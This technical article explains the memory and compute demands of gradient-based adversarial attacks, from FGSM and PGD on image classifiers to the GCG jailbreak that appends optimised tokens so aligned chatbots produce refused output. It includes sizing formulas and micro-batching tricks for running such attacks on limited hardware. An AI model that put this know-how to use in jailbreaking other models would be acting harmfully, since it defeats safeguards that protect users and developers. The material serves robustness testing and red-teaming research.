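# Compute and memory limits on adversarial attacks against neural networks

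## How gradient attacks on neural networks work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. For an image classifier, the alteration is usually a pattern added to the pixels that is too faint for a person to notice but changes the label the model assigns. For a language model, it is usually extra text in the prompt, meant to elicit output that the developer trained the model to refuse. Researchers also build adversarial examples to measure robustness, and they need strong attacks because a weak one makes a fragile model look safe.

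Adversarial attacks are older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces them to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and independently Battista Biggio and colleagues, found the approach that still dominates, which is to write the attack as an optimisation problem and solve it with gradients. Computing gradients for a large model can take more memory and computation than the attacker has.

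### Loss, forward pass and backward pass

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers (the weights), applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. Computing the output from the input is called the forward pass, and the intermediate values are called activations. A loss function then reduces the output to one number, which measures how far the output is from some target. During training, the target is the right answer, and the developer adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input, either to raise the loss on the right answer or to lower the loss on a chosen wrong answer.

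The hard part is knowing which way to adjust the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and testing a small change to each would take 150,528 forward passes. A single backward pass replaces all these tests. It starts at the loss and works back through the layers, using the chain rule to turn the derivative with respect to each layer's output into the derivative with respect to its input. At the first layer, this produces the input gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each number in the image rose, with the weights held fixed.

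Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of the research organisation Epoch AI counted the floating-point operations (FLOPs) in the forward and backward passes. When training a deep network, the backward pass takes about twice as many as the forward pass, because nearly every layer needs two multiplications of the same size, one to compute the gradient of its weights and one to carry the error signal back to the previous layer. An attack doesn't need the weight gradients, and if the software skips them, the backward pass takes roughly as much computation as the forward pass. It still needs more memory, because many activations have to be stored until the backward pass reaches them.

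An attacker needs the model's weights to run the backward pass and compute gradients. This is called white-box access, while an attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. NIST defines white-box access more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and describes a range of gray-box cases in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. NIST acknowledges that white-box access is a very strong assumption, but defends it as a way to test systems against the worst case. Even with the weights, an attacker may not have enough memory to compute gradients. Anyone can download the weights of an open model with 70 billion parameters, but most people who do so lack the GPU memory to run a backward pass through it.

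### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest gradient attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the weights, J the loss, ∇ₓJ the input gradient, and ε the most any pixel can change. If the loss is approximately linear near x, the attacker increases it most by moving every pixel by the full ε, up where the derivative is positive and down where it is negative, regardless of the derivative's size.

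A linear model with three inputs shows how a gradient attack works. Let the score be 0.5a − 0.3b + 0.2c, where a positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". The input (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.16, so the model classifies it as "cat". The gradient of the score with respect to the inputs is the list of weights. To lower the score by changing each input by ε = 0.2, an attacker subtracts 0.2 from a and c, which have positive weights, and adds 0.2 to b, which has a negative weight. The new input (0.2, 0.4, −0.1) scores −0.04, so the model classifies it as "dog". The score fell by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2.

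A change of 0.2 is large for inputs of that size, but the change needed shrinks as the number of inputs grows. If a model has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, changing each input by ε in the direction given by the gradient moves the score by εmn. If the toy model had 3,000 inputs with the same average weight, a change of 0.0002 to each would produce the same drop of 0.2. An attacker who picked the signs at random would move the score far less, because most of the changes would cancel. For weights of equal size, the typical shift would be εm√n, which for 3,000 inputs is about 55 times smaller. That factor is a rough measure of the advantage the gradient gives, which an attacker without it has to make up by other means.

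For logistic regression, the method gives the most damaging change that the cap allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images altered with ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear pieces so that they are easy to train, and the team hypothesized that this leaves them linear enough to attack. A deeper "maxout" network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong. The attack took one forward and one backward pass per image.

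### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The straight-line assumption gets worse the further the input moves, and a network trained to withstand the one-step attack can still fall to an attacker who looks again after each small move. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does so. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

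where L is the loss, α is a step size, usually smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which returns the input to the allowed set whenever a step has left it. With a cap on each pixel, projection is only clipping: any pixel that has drifted more than ε from its original value goes back to the edge of its range.

Each step needs the gradient at the point the previous step reached, so the steps must run one after another, and an attack of K steps needs K forward passes and K backward passes. Memory use does not grow with K, because the attacker can discard one step's activations before beginning the next. Attackers often run PGD from several random starting points in case one fails, and R starts require R times as much compute.

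On two standard sets of small images, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levelled off after a small number of PGD steps. They then ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on input gradients alone would do much better than PGD, and compared the idea to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if an adversary with bounded computing power cannot break it. They acknowledged that there might be isolated points with a much higher loss that gradient methods would rarely find. Although this evidence comes from small networks, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, a study of models that take both images and text, describes PGD as still the standard benchmark attack in 2025.

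### Why text is harder

The attacks described so far depend on making small changes to an input. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can only replace one token with another. A gradient still exists, because the model first converts each token into a list of numbers, and the loss has a derivative with respect to those numbers. But a small step along that derivative nearly always produces a list that doesn't correspond to any token.

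*HotFlip* (2017), a method for fooling text classifiers, uses the gradient to estimate the effect of swapping tokens. It represents each token as a "one-hot" vector, which has one slot for each vocabulary entry, with a 1 in the slot of the token present and 0 everywhere else. The gradient has a component for every token that could stand in that position, and the estimated effect of replacing token v with token w is the component for w minus the component for v. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that a single backward pass replaces a forward pass for every possible swap. For 20 positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, that is one backward pass instead of about 600,000 forward passes. The estimate can be badly wrong because it assumes the effect is linear, even though a swap may be a large change. The swaps it suggests therefore still need to be tested.

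For some years this was not enough against chatbots. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) found that existing text attacks had limited success against models trained to refuse harmful requests, which could mean either that the models were robust or that the attacks were weak. To distinguish the two, the paper proposed testing attacks on cases where a successful prompt is known to exist. A brute-force search first finds prompts that make a model emit some rare string, and the attack then has to find such a prompt too. If it fails, the attack is too weak.

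### One iteration of Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Within weeks, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced a stronger attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG appends a sequence of tokens to a request and improves the sequence by swapping one token at a time. The loss is the negative log-probability of an opening that the attacker has chosen for the model's reply, so a lower loss means the model is more likely to begin with that opening.

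Each iteration starts with one forward and one backward pass on the current text. The attacker uses the resulting gradient to rank the possible replacement tokens at every position, as in *HotFlip*, and keeps a shortlist for each position. The attacker then generates a random sample of candidate texts, each of which replaces one token of the current text with one from that position's shortlist. A forward pass on each candidate gives its true loss, which the gradient only estimates. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the current text for the next iteration.

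GCG works the same way as an earlier method, AutoPrompt, except that AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues reported that, with the same number of forward passes per iteration, GCG made the open chatbot Vicuna produce the exact target text in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%, while two methods that relax tokens into continuous values never succeeded. For Vicuna at least, earlier attacks had failed because they were weak. GCG and AutoPrompt used about the same amount of computation, so the comparison also shows that attacks with similar compute can differ greatly in strength.

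Within each iteration, computing the gradient adds little to the running time but takes a lot of memory. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) calculated the computation for a version of the attack that tests 128 candidates per iteration. They counted the gradient as three forward passes, a generous estimate, and it still made up only about 2% of the combined work on candidates and gradient. But a backward pass often needs two to four times the GPU memory of a forward pass, according to Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) in *FlashRT*, so the gradient can determine whether the attack fits on the hardware.

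Researchers disagree about whether the gradient is useful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that discrete optimisation over text is extremely inefficient and close to random search, and that human experts still find the best attacks. GCG's design gives this view some support. Its forward passes would pick the best candidate wherever the candidates came from, so the gradient helps only to the extent that its shortlists contain more good swaps than a random draw would.

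GCG, published in 2023, is best seen as the starting point of a large family of methods. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) gathered more than 15 text optimisers into one software framework, some using gradients and some only the loss. *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to devise new attack algorithms and compared them with more than 30 existing methods. Much of this work aims to reach a low loss with fewer passes or less compute per pass.

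### Memory, computation and queries

An attack can be demanding in three different ways. One is memory. The GPUs must hold the weights, the activations kept for the backward pass, and whatever else the step requires, all at the same time. Memory acts as a threshold, so a step that needs 90 gigabytes cannot run on an 80-gigabyte card, even slowly, unless the attacker changes the procedure.

Computation is the total number of FLOPs used over the whole attack. A forward pass takes about 2NL FLOPs for a language model with N parameters and a text of L tokens, by the standard approximation that Ehghaghi and colleagues use, so a 7-billion-parameter model processing 100 tokens needs about 1.4 trillion. An attacker with a slow GPU can perform as many FLOPs as one with a fast GPU by running it for longer.

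Queries are calls to a model that somebody else runs. They use almost none of the attacker's own memory or computation, but the model's owner can charge for them or limit their number. NIST calls reducing the number of queries the primary challenge in black-box attacks, and reports that recent techniques against classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000. Many evaluations of language models use the word more loosely, giving each attack a fixed "query budget" and counting one round of refinement as one query. Ehghaghi and colleagues object that this treats all rounds as if they took the same amount of computation. A round of GCG contains more than a hundred forward passes, while a round of a template attack, which only rewrites the prompt in a ready-made form, needs little more than one reply from the model.

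An attacker who is short of one resource can often use more of another. Someone without the memory to store every activation can store a few and recompute the rest, which takes extra computation. Someone with few queries can optimise text against a small model on their own hardware and send only the result to the large one, in the hope that the attack transfers. Someone who can't compute a gradient, because they lack the weights or the memory, can estimate one by making small changes to the input and measuring the loss from the model's outputs. These substitutions can be very inefficient. Estimating a single gradient for the 224-by-224 image by changing one number at a time takes 150,528 forward passes, plus one for the unaltered image, and each pass is a query if the model runs on someone else's server.

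## How much memory one gradient takes

The GPU has to hold the model's weights throughout an attack. A forward pass needs fairly little additional memory, but a backward pass also needs the stored activations, which grow with the length and number of the texts. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the activations take about 2% as much memory as the weights for a 100-token prompt, and more than five times as much as the weights for a text of 32,768 tokens.

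### Why the backward pass needs stored activations

Suppose a network takes a single number x as input, multiplies it by a weight w₁ to give a, squares a to give b, and multiplies b by a weight w₂ to give the loss. With x = 2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, the forward pass gives a = 6, b = 36 and a loss of 18. If only the loss is needed, the software can discard x as soon as it has computed a, and a as soon as it has computed b.

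By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to x is the product of the slopes of the three operations, w₂ · 2a · w₁ = 0.5 × 12 × 3 = 18. The product contains a because the slope of a square depends on the point, so the software has to keep a until the backward pass reaches the squaring step. It can discard x and b, since multiplication by a constant has the same slope everywhere. Training the network requires keeping all three values, because the derivative with respect to w₁ is w₂ · 2a · x = 12, which contains x, and the derivative with respect to w₂ is b.

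Real layers follow the same rules, with large tables in place of single numbers. A linear layer, which multiplies its input by a table of weights, needs that input only to compute the gradient of the weights, so an attack doesn't have to store it. An attack does need the input (or sometimes the output) of a nonlinear function. An operation that multiplies two activations needs both, because the derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor.

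Bhatia and Dangel (2024), in *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation*, measured memory use with and without gradients on a stack of layers whose intermediate results each took 512 MiB. Without gradients, memory stopped growing after two layers, because the software never held more than three of these results at once. When they asked for the gradients of all the weights, memory grew by 512 MiB per layer.

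### What a transformer layer stores

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Every layer has the same design, with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

The attention part moves information between tokens. For every token it computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of h numbers. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for the pair. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token receives the weighted average of the values. The layer does this separately in several "heads", each with its own slice of the h numbers. If the number of heads is a, a text of s tokens produces a × s × s scores.

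The feed-forward part processes each token separately. One linear layer expands the token's list of h numbers to 4h, a nonlinear function (GeLU) transforms them, and another linear layer reduces the list to h again. A "layer norm" before each part rescales the numbers. During training, developers may also use dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero. The software then has to store a mask, at one byte per value, that records which values it set to zero.

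Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, added up what one such layer stores during training. They assumed 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, and left out small items such as the mean and variance inside a layer norm. A batch of b texts contains sb tokens, so one list of h numbers for every token takes 2sbh bytes. The expanded lists in the feed-forward part take 8sbh, and one table of attention scores per text takes 2as²b. The total for a layer is

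sbh(34 + 5as/h) bytes.

Adapting this formula to an attack means removing two kinds of item from the list: the inputs of linear layers, which are needed only for weight gradients, and everything that belongs to dropout, which is off outside training. The first column of numbers below is the count by Korthikanti and colleagues. The second is adapted from that count and does not appear in their paper.

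| Stored item | Training | Attack, weights frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Shared input of the query, key and value layers | 2sbh | – |
| Queries and keys | 4sbh | 4sbh |
| Softmax output | 2as²b | 2as²b |
| Dropout mask for the softmax output | as²b | – |
| Softmax output after dropout | 2as²b | – |
| Values | 2sbh | 2sbh |
| Input of the linear layer that ends the attention part | 2sbh | – |
| Dropout mask after attention | sbh | – |
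| Input of the first feed-forward layer | 2sbh | – |
| Input of GeLU | 8sbh | 8sbh |
| Input of the second feed-forward layer | 8sbh | – |
| Dropout mask after the feed-forward part | sbh | – |
| Inputs of the two layer norms | 4sbh | 4sbh |
| **Total** | **sbh(34 + 5as/h)** | **sbh(18 + 2as/h)** |

The attention rows are the least obvious. Queries and keys stay in memory because the layer multiplies them by each other and neither is a weight. The softmax output and the values stay for the same reason. Training with dropout requires storing the softmax output from before dropout, to compute the derivative of softmax, and from after it, to compute the derivative of the multiplication by the values. Without dropout the two are identical, so one copy is enough.

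An attacker who changes only the input also doesn't need to store the weight gradients or optimiser state used in training. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. For 7 billion weights, these averages take 56 GB in 32-bit numbers, and the gradients take another 14 GB in 16-bit numbers.

### A model with 7 billion parameters

A common shape for a small open model is 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32 heads. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of weights in a standard transformer at about 12 × layers × h², where h is the width, which gives 6.4 billion here. The formula excludes the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, which bring the total to about 7 billion. At two bytes each, the weights take about 14 GB.

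For one input of 100 tokens, sbh is 409,600 and the bracket is 18 + 1.6 = 19.6, so each layer stores 8 MB and the whole model stores 0.26 GB. Training on the same text would store about 0.5 GB. A GPU that can hold the model can probably also hold the activations for one short prompt.

Computing gradients for 512 such inputs at once takes 512 times as much memory, or 131 GB, which exceeds the capacity of an 80 GB card even without counting the weights. An attacker who optimises one piece of text against hundreds of different requests can run into this limit, and would then have to split the inputs into micro-batches and process them in turn. GCG avoids this limit when testing its candidates because it uses only forward passes to test them.

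Memory grows faster with the length of the texts than with their number. Doubling the number of texts doubles both the 18sbh term and the attention term, 2as²b, but doubling their length quadruples the attention term. For a single text of 32,768 tokens, the 18sbh term comes to 77 GB over the 32 layers, and the attention term adds another 2,200 GB. In this model, the attention term overtakes all the others combined at 1,152 tokens, a few pages of text.

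### How attention kernels remove the quadratic term

If every attack had to store the full table of attention scores, computing gradients through long documents would take more memory than nearly anyone has. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) computes attention without ever writing the full table to the GPU's main memory. Its GPU program, called a kernel, loads small blocks of queries, keys and values into the fast memory on the processor, computes the scores for each block, adds the result to a running total and discards the scores. Softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, which isn't known until the last block, so the kernel keeps the largest score so far and the running sum for each row, and rescales the earlier results whenever these change.

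The backward pass needs the scores again, so the kernel recomputes them block by block from the queries, keys and values. On a medium-sized GPT-2 model, Dao and colleagues counted 75.2 billion operations for a forward and backward pass through attention, against 66.6 billion for the standard method. The time still fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, because traffic to and from main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB. Recomputing activations to save memory (checkpointing) usually makes an attack slower, but here it saves memory without adding time.

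FlashAttention computes the same output as ordinary attention, up to rounding, so an attacker loses no accuracy in the gradient. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that computation still grows quadratically with sequence length, while memory grows only linearly. *MEMO* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes FlashAttention as the de facto standard for language models.

To recompute the scores, the kernel needs the attention output, which the attack column above leaves out. Storing it adds 2sbh, so the attack formula becomes 20sbh per layer, plus a few numbers per token for softmax. The activations for the 32,768-token text then take 86 GB instead of almost 2,300 GB.

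Zhao and colleagues calculated that training a model of the same shape on one text of a million tokens requires 4,096 GB of stored activations. Without the dropout masks and quadratic terms, the formula by Korthikanti and colleagues gives the same figure. It reduces to 32sbh per layer, which for 32 layers and 2²⁰ tokens is exactly 4,096 GB in binary units. The attack formula gives 2,560 GB for the same text.

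Many newer models store more than this because their feed-forward part has an extra branch. In the Llama family, two linear layers expand each token's list in parallel, and the model applies a nonlinear function to one result and multiplies it by the other. *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) counts 20.67 stored numbers per token per unit of width for a Llama 2 layer trained with FlashAttention, 11.67 of them in the feed-forward part. An attacker with frozen weights can delete the inputs of linear layers here too. That leaves the queries, keys, values and attention output (4), the inputs of the two normalisation steps (2), and three expanded lists of 2.67 each (8). These 14 numbers take 28 bytes, so the 32,768-token text needs about 120 GB.

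### The output logits

After the last layer, the model computes the logits, which are scores for every vocabulary entry at every position in the text. The loss depends on these scores. For a vocabulary of v entries, the logits take 4sbv bytes, since software usually computes this step in 32-bit numbers. Korthikanti and colleagues treated them as negligible in 2022. In their 22-billion-parameter model, with a vocabulary of 51,200, the logits take about half a percent of the activation memory.

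Vocabularies have grown since, and FlashAttention has removed what was then the largest use of memory. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the logits take 51 MB for a 100-token input and 17 GB for a 32,768-token input. *Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM* (2025) also counts the softmax probabilities, which take as much memory as the logits and would bring the total for the longer input to 34 GB.

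Wijmans, Huval and colleagues (2024) found in *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* that this last step took 65% of the memory for training Llama 3 8B, and 89% for Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model with a vocabulary of 256,128. Those shares are high partly because the training setup already used checkpointing and divided the weights among 16 GPUs. But the absolute amounts are large in any setup. For one text of 80,000 tokens, Gemma's output probabilities alone fill an 80 GB card.

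A kernel similar to FlashAttention can compute the loss without storing all the logits at once. The loss at each position depends only on the correct token's logit and a sum over the others, so the kernel can compute the logits in blocks, updating the sum and discarding each block as it goes. For Gemma 2 2B, this cut the memory for computing the loss from 24 GB to 1 MB.

A simpler way to save memory when attacking a language model is to compute logits only at the positions used in the loss. These are usually just the target text, such as the opening the attacker wants the reply to have. For a 20-token target at the end of a 32,768-token text, this reduces the memory for logits from 17 GB to 10 MB.

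The shortcut helps less when the target is long. *MARAGE* (2025) studies attacks that make a model repeat the private documents it has retrieved to answer a question, so the target is as long as the documents. It reports that GCG on Llama 3 8B can use over 1,000 GB with 512 candidates and targets of more than 300 words, although 512 candidates with short targets fit on one 80 GB card. At roughly 400 tokens per target, a single table of logits for all 512 candidates would take 105 GB, even though testing candidates involves no backward pass.

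Formulas like these give a minimum, and real attacks use more. Wang and colleagues, whose default model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, report 264.1 GB for a standard implementation of GCG with a context of 32,000 tokens. For a model of that size, the weights, activations and two logit tables above add up to about 170 GB. Some of the difference could be short-lived temporary results. Memory is also wasted when free space is split into pieces. In one training run, Zhao and colleagues saw a request for 4 GB fail for this reason while more than 4 GB was reserved but unused. Freezing the weights might save part of the rest, since Wang and colleagues say their backward pass stores gradients for the parameters, which an attack doesn't need.

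### How much computation a gradient takes

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, counts one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token in a forward pass, which gives the usual 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. A full backward pass takes twice that, so one training step takes 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. An attack that skips the weight gradients takes 4. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens, skipping them reduces the total from 4.2 trillion FLOPs to 2.8 trillion.

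The attacker should therefore be able to run 1.5 times as many steps in the same time, with the same gradients. Bu (2022), in *Accelerating Adversarial Perturbation by 50% with Semi-backward Propagation*, tested this in six software libraries for attacks on image classifiers. Freezing the weights made a 50-step PGD attack 1.36 to 1.48 times faster. Freezing them takes one line of code, which has to come before the forward pass because the software records what the backward pass will need during that pass. Several of the libraries became faster even though they already requested only the input gradient at the end.

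Bu also measured a speedup of 1.27 for Square, an attack that searches at random and uses no gradients, so a shorter backward pass cannot be the reason. A likely explanation is that the software has less to record during the forward pass when the weights are frozen. If so, this may also explain some of the speedup for PGD.

FLOPs are only a rough guide to time. For one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model in training, Korthikanti and colleagues measured 7.7 milliseconds for the forward pass and 11.9 for the backward pass. The backward pass took about 1.5 times as long as the forward pass, although it requires twice as many FLOPs.

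The estimate of 2 FLOPs per parameter also leaves out the attention scores, which involve no weights. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives the forward pass through one layer as 24bsh² + 4bs²h FLOPs, where b is the batch size, s is the sequence length in tokens, h is the hidden size, and the second term is attention. Attention therefore adds s/(6h) relative to the first term, which for the example model is 0.4% at 100 tokens and 133% at 32,768. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for writing code, halves the attention term because in most language models a token attends only to the tokens before it, and efficient software skips the other half of the scores. Attention then adds 67% at 32,768 tokens.

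Freezing the weights saves no computation in the attention products. Both factors in each product are activations that depend on the input, so the backward pass has to compute a gradient for each. At 32,768 tokens, with the halved attention term, the backward pass of an attack takes about 1.4 times as much computation as the forward pass. Recomputing the attention scores, as FlashAttention does, adds somewhat more.

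### Convolutional image models

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so it has few weights and many activations. In the stack of layers that Bhatia and Dangel measured, each layer had 576 weights, which took about 2 kilobytes, while its output for a batch of 256 images took 512 MiB.

For these models, activation memory is proportional to the number of images times the sum of height × width × channels over all layers. There is no quadratic term, so an image with twice as many pixels takes about twice as much memory. ResNet-101, a widely used classifier with about 45 million parameters, needed 7.83 GiB for 64 images in Bhatia and Dangel's tests, or about 0.12 GiB per image. Its weights take less than 0.2 GiB. A single image fits on almost any GPU, and memory becomes a limit when many images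 are processed at once.

According to Epoch AI, deep convolutional networks almost always have the usual backward-to-forward FLOP ratio of about 2:1 in training. Across all kinds of network, the ratio ranges from 1:1 to 3:1. It is highest for linear layers with small batches, where updating the weights is a large share of the work, and an attack also skips that step.

Bu found that freezing the weights of a convolutional network reduced memory use by only about 5%. The saving should be larger, as it is in a transformer, because convolution is linear in its input. Bhatia and Dangel later traced the problem to PyTorch, which most researchers use to write attacks. The 2024 version they tested discarded the inputs of ordinary linear layers when the weights were frozen, but kept the inputs of convolutions. ResNet-101 took 7.83 GiB whether they computed the gradients of all the weights or only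 the gradient of the input.

Replacing the convolutions with a version that discards its inputs reduced the total only to 7.78 GiB, because most of those inputs stayed in memory anyway. Most convolutions take their input from a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, and PyTorch stores the ReLU's output for the backward pass. But the slope of ReLU is always 0 or 1, and one byte per value is enough to record which. Using a ReLU that stored this mask instead of its 32-bit output reduced the total to 5.24 GiB, with no loss of speed.

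Those tests ran the network in training mode, where batch normalisation rescales each value using the average and spread of the current batch. A finished classifier uses fixed values for both, which makes the step linear, so an attack doesn't need to store its input and the memory savings are larger. For EfficientNetV2-L, a larger classifier, the memory needed for an input gradient on 64 images fell from 26.81 GiB to 18.64 GiB in training mode and to 10.45 GiB with the fixed values.

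## What a batch is in an attack and when it must fit in memory

An attacker without enough memory to process a whole batch at once can usually split it into smaller groups and get the same result more slowly. Whether this works, and how much memory each group needs, depends on what the batch contains, and papers on adversarial attacks use "batch" for at least five different things.

### Five kinds of batch

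| What the batch contains | Passes needed | What the attacker does with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs, each with its own alteration | Forward and backward for each input | Updates each input separately |
| Candidates in a token search | Forward only | Keeps the candidate with the lowest loss |
| Prompts or images that share one alteration | Forward and backward for each prompt or image | Adds up the gradients |
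| Several models attacked with the same input | Forward and backward for each model | Adds up the gradients |
| Random samples of a randomised defence | Forward and backward for each sample | Averages the gradients |

When the inputs are attacked independently, batching them only saves time. Someone measuring a classifier's robustness may run PGD on thousands of images, and each image gets its own pattern. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked 25 text prompts in parallel on one 40 GB GPU, using a version of PGD that adjusts a set of weights over the vocabulary at each position. Each input affects only its own loss, so the software can add up all the losses and run a single backward pass, and each input still receives its own gradient. Batch normalisation in training mode is an exception, because each image's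 gradient then depends on the other images in the batch.

In Zou and colleagues' pseudocode for GCG, "batch size" is the number of candidates per iteration, so a batch of 512 means 512 forward passes. A batch of 64 in PGD instead means storing activations for 64 inputs until the backward pass reaches them.

Random samples matter when the model or its defence behaves differently on each run. If a defence adds random noise to an image before the model classifies it, the gradient depends on the noise, and a step that works for one draw may fail for the next. The attacker can average the gradients from several draws to estimate the gradient of the expected loss. The error of this estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so reducing it to a quarter takes 16 times as many forward and backward passes.

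*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to the randomness in a chatbot's replies. Its loss combines up to four replies to the same prompt: a fixed one, the most likely one, a random one and the most harmful one found so far. A second model, the judge, scores how harmful each reply is, and the scores determine each reply's weight in the loss. Adding more random replies made little difference after accounting for the extra computation.

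### Computing a gradient in pieces

When several inputs share one alteration, the attacker wants the gradient of the total loss, L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives:

∇(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) = ∇L₁ + ∇L₂ + … + ∇Lₙ

An attacker can split a batch into micro-batches. The software runs a forward and a backward pass on the first micro-batch, adds the gradient to a running total, discards the activations and moves on to the next. This method, called gradient accumulation, gives the same gradient as processing the whole batch at once, apart from rounding.

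Suppose an attacker adds one number δ to each of the inputs 1, 2 and 4, and the loss for an input x is (x + δ)². At δ = 0 the three gradients are 2, 4 and 8, which add up to 14. A micro-batch with the first two inputs gives 6, and a second with the last input gives 8, so the total is still 14. When micro-batches differ in size, however, averaging their average gradients can give the wrong result. Here it gives 5.5, the average of 3 and 8, while the average of the three gradients is about 4.7.

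The attacker also has to sum the gradients from all the micro-batches before taking the sign. If two micro-batches give gradients of 1 and −3, the total is −2, and PGD takes one step based on the sign of that total. Stepping after each micro-batch would move the input one way and then back.

For the 7-billion-parameter model in the previous section, the activations for 512 prompts of 100 tokens take 131 GB. If the prompts are split into 16 micro-batches of 32, the activations take about 8 GB at a time, which fits easily on a 40 GB card alongside 14 GB of weights. Computing the gradient takes about 1.4 quadrillion FLOPs either way. The running total of the gradient takes almost no memory, because it has one number for each thing the attacker can change. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, that is 640,000 numbers, or 2.6 MB. In training, the total has one number for every weight.

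Developers of large models depend on this method. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary et al., 2022) describes training a language model with 530 billion parameters on batches of 1,920 texts. The training run already used checkpointing to store only the values that pass from one layer to the next, but for a full batch these would still have taken 16.9 TB. Splitting the batch into 1,920 micro-batches of one text each cuts the peak to 8.8 GB.

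Splitting the batch did not reduce the memory for weights, weight gradients and optimiser state, which came to more than 10 TB. Of these, an attack needs only the weights. The model's 530 billion weights take 1.06 TB at two bytes each, so an attacker would need fourteen 80 GB GPUs just to load them.

Leaving out small items such as the running total, the memory an attack needs is

W + m × A,

where W is the memory for the weights, A is the memory for one input's activations and m is the number of inputs in a micro-batch. The size of the full batch does not appear. The least an attacker can manage with is W + A, and someone who has less than that cannot solve the problem with smaller batches.

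### What small micro-batches cost

When an attacker splits a batch into micro-batches, the number of FLOPs stays the same, but the running time usually goes up because the GPU has to read all the weights from its main memory for every pass. Each weight takes up two bytes, and a forward pass uses it for two FLOPs per token, so the GPU does one FLOP per byte read for each token in the micro-batch. The A100 GPUs that Smith and colleagues used can perform 312 trillion FLOPs per second and read roughly 2 TB per second. They spend more time reading weights than computing when a micro-batch has fewer than about 156 tokens.

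A single 100-token prompt is below this threshold, but ten are well above it. In practice, a micro-batch must be somewhat larger than the threshold to approach full speed, because starting each operation also takes time. A single text of 32,768 tokens is enough to keep the GPU busy, so attackers working with long texts, who most need small micro-batches, lose the least speed by using them.

When a model is too large for one GPU, splitting the batch can make the attack faster. In a common arrangement called a pipeline, the first GPU holds the first few layers, the second holds the next few, and so on. If the attacker sends one undivided batch through the pipeline, only one GPU works at a time. If the batch is split into k micro-batches, the first GPU can start on the second micro-batch while the second GPU works on the first. Smith and colleagues give the achievable share of full speed as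 k/(k + p − 1), where p is the number of stages. With eight stages, one batch reaches 12.5% of full speed and 32 micro-batches reach 82%. Each GPU must store activations for every micro-batch in progress, but a suitable schedule keeps at most p in progress at once.

### Candidates in GCG

When GCG attacks a single prompt, its backward pass handles only one text, so there is no batch to split. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes a predictable spike in memory use during this pass in every iteration. The forward passes on the candidates take most of the time, as Wang and colleagues also found when profiling the attack on long texts.

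The candidates are easy to split into smaller batches because the attacker doesn't need their gradients. The attacker can test a few at a time, record their losses and keep the best one. *nanoGCG*, a widely used implementation from the AI security company Gray Swan AI, has separate settings for how many candidates to test per iteration and how many to test at once, and only the first affects which candidate is chosen.

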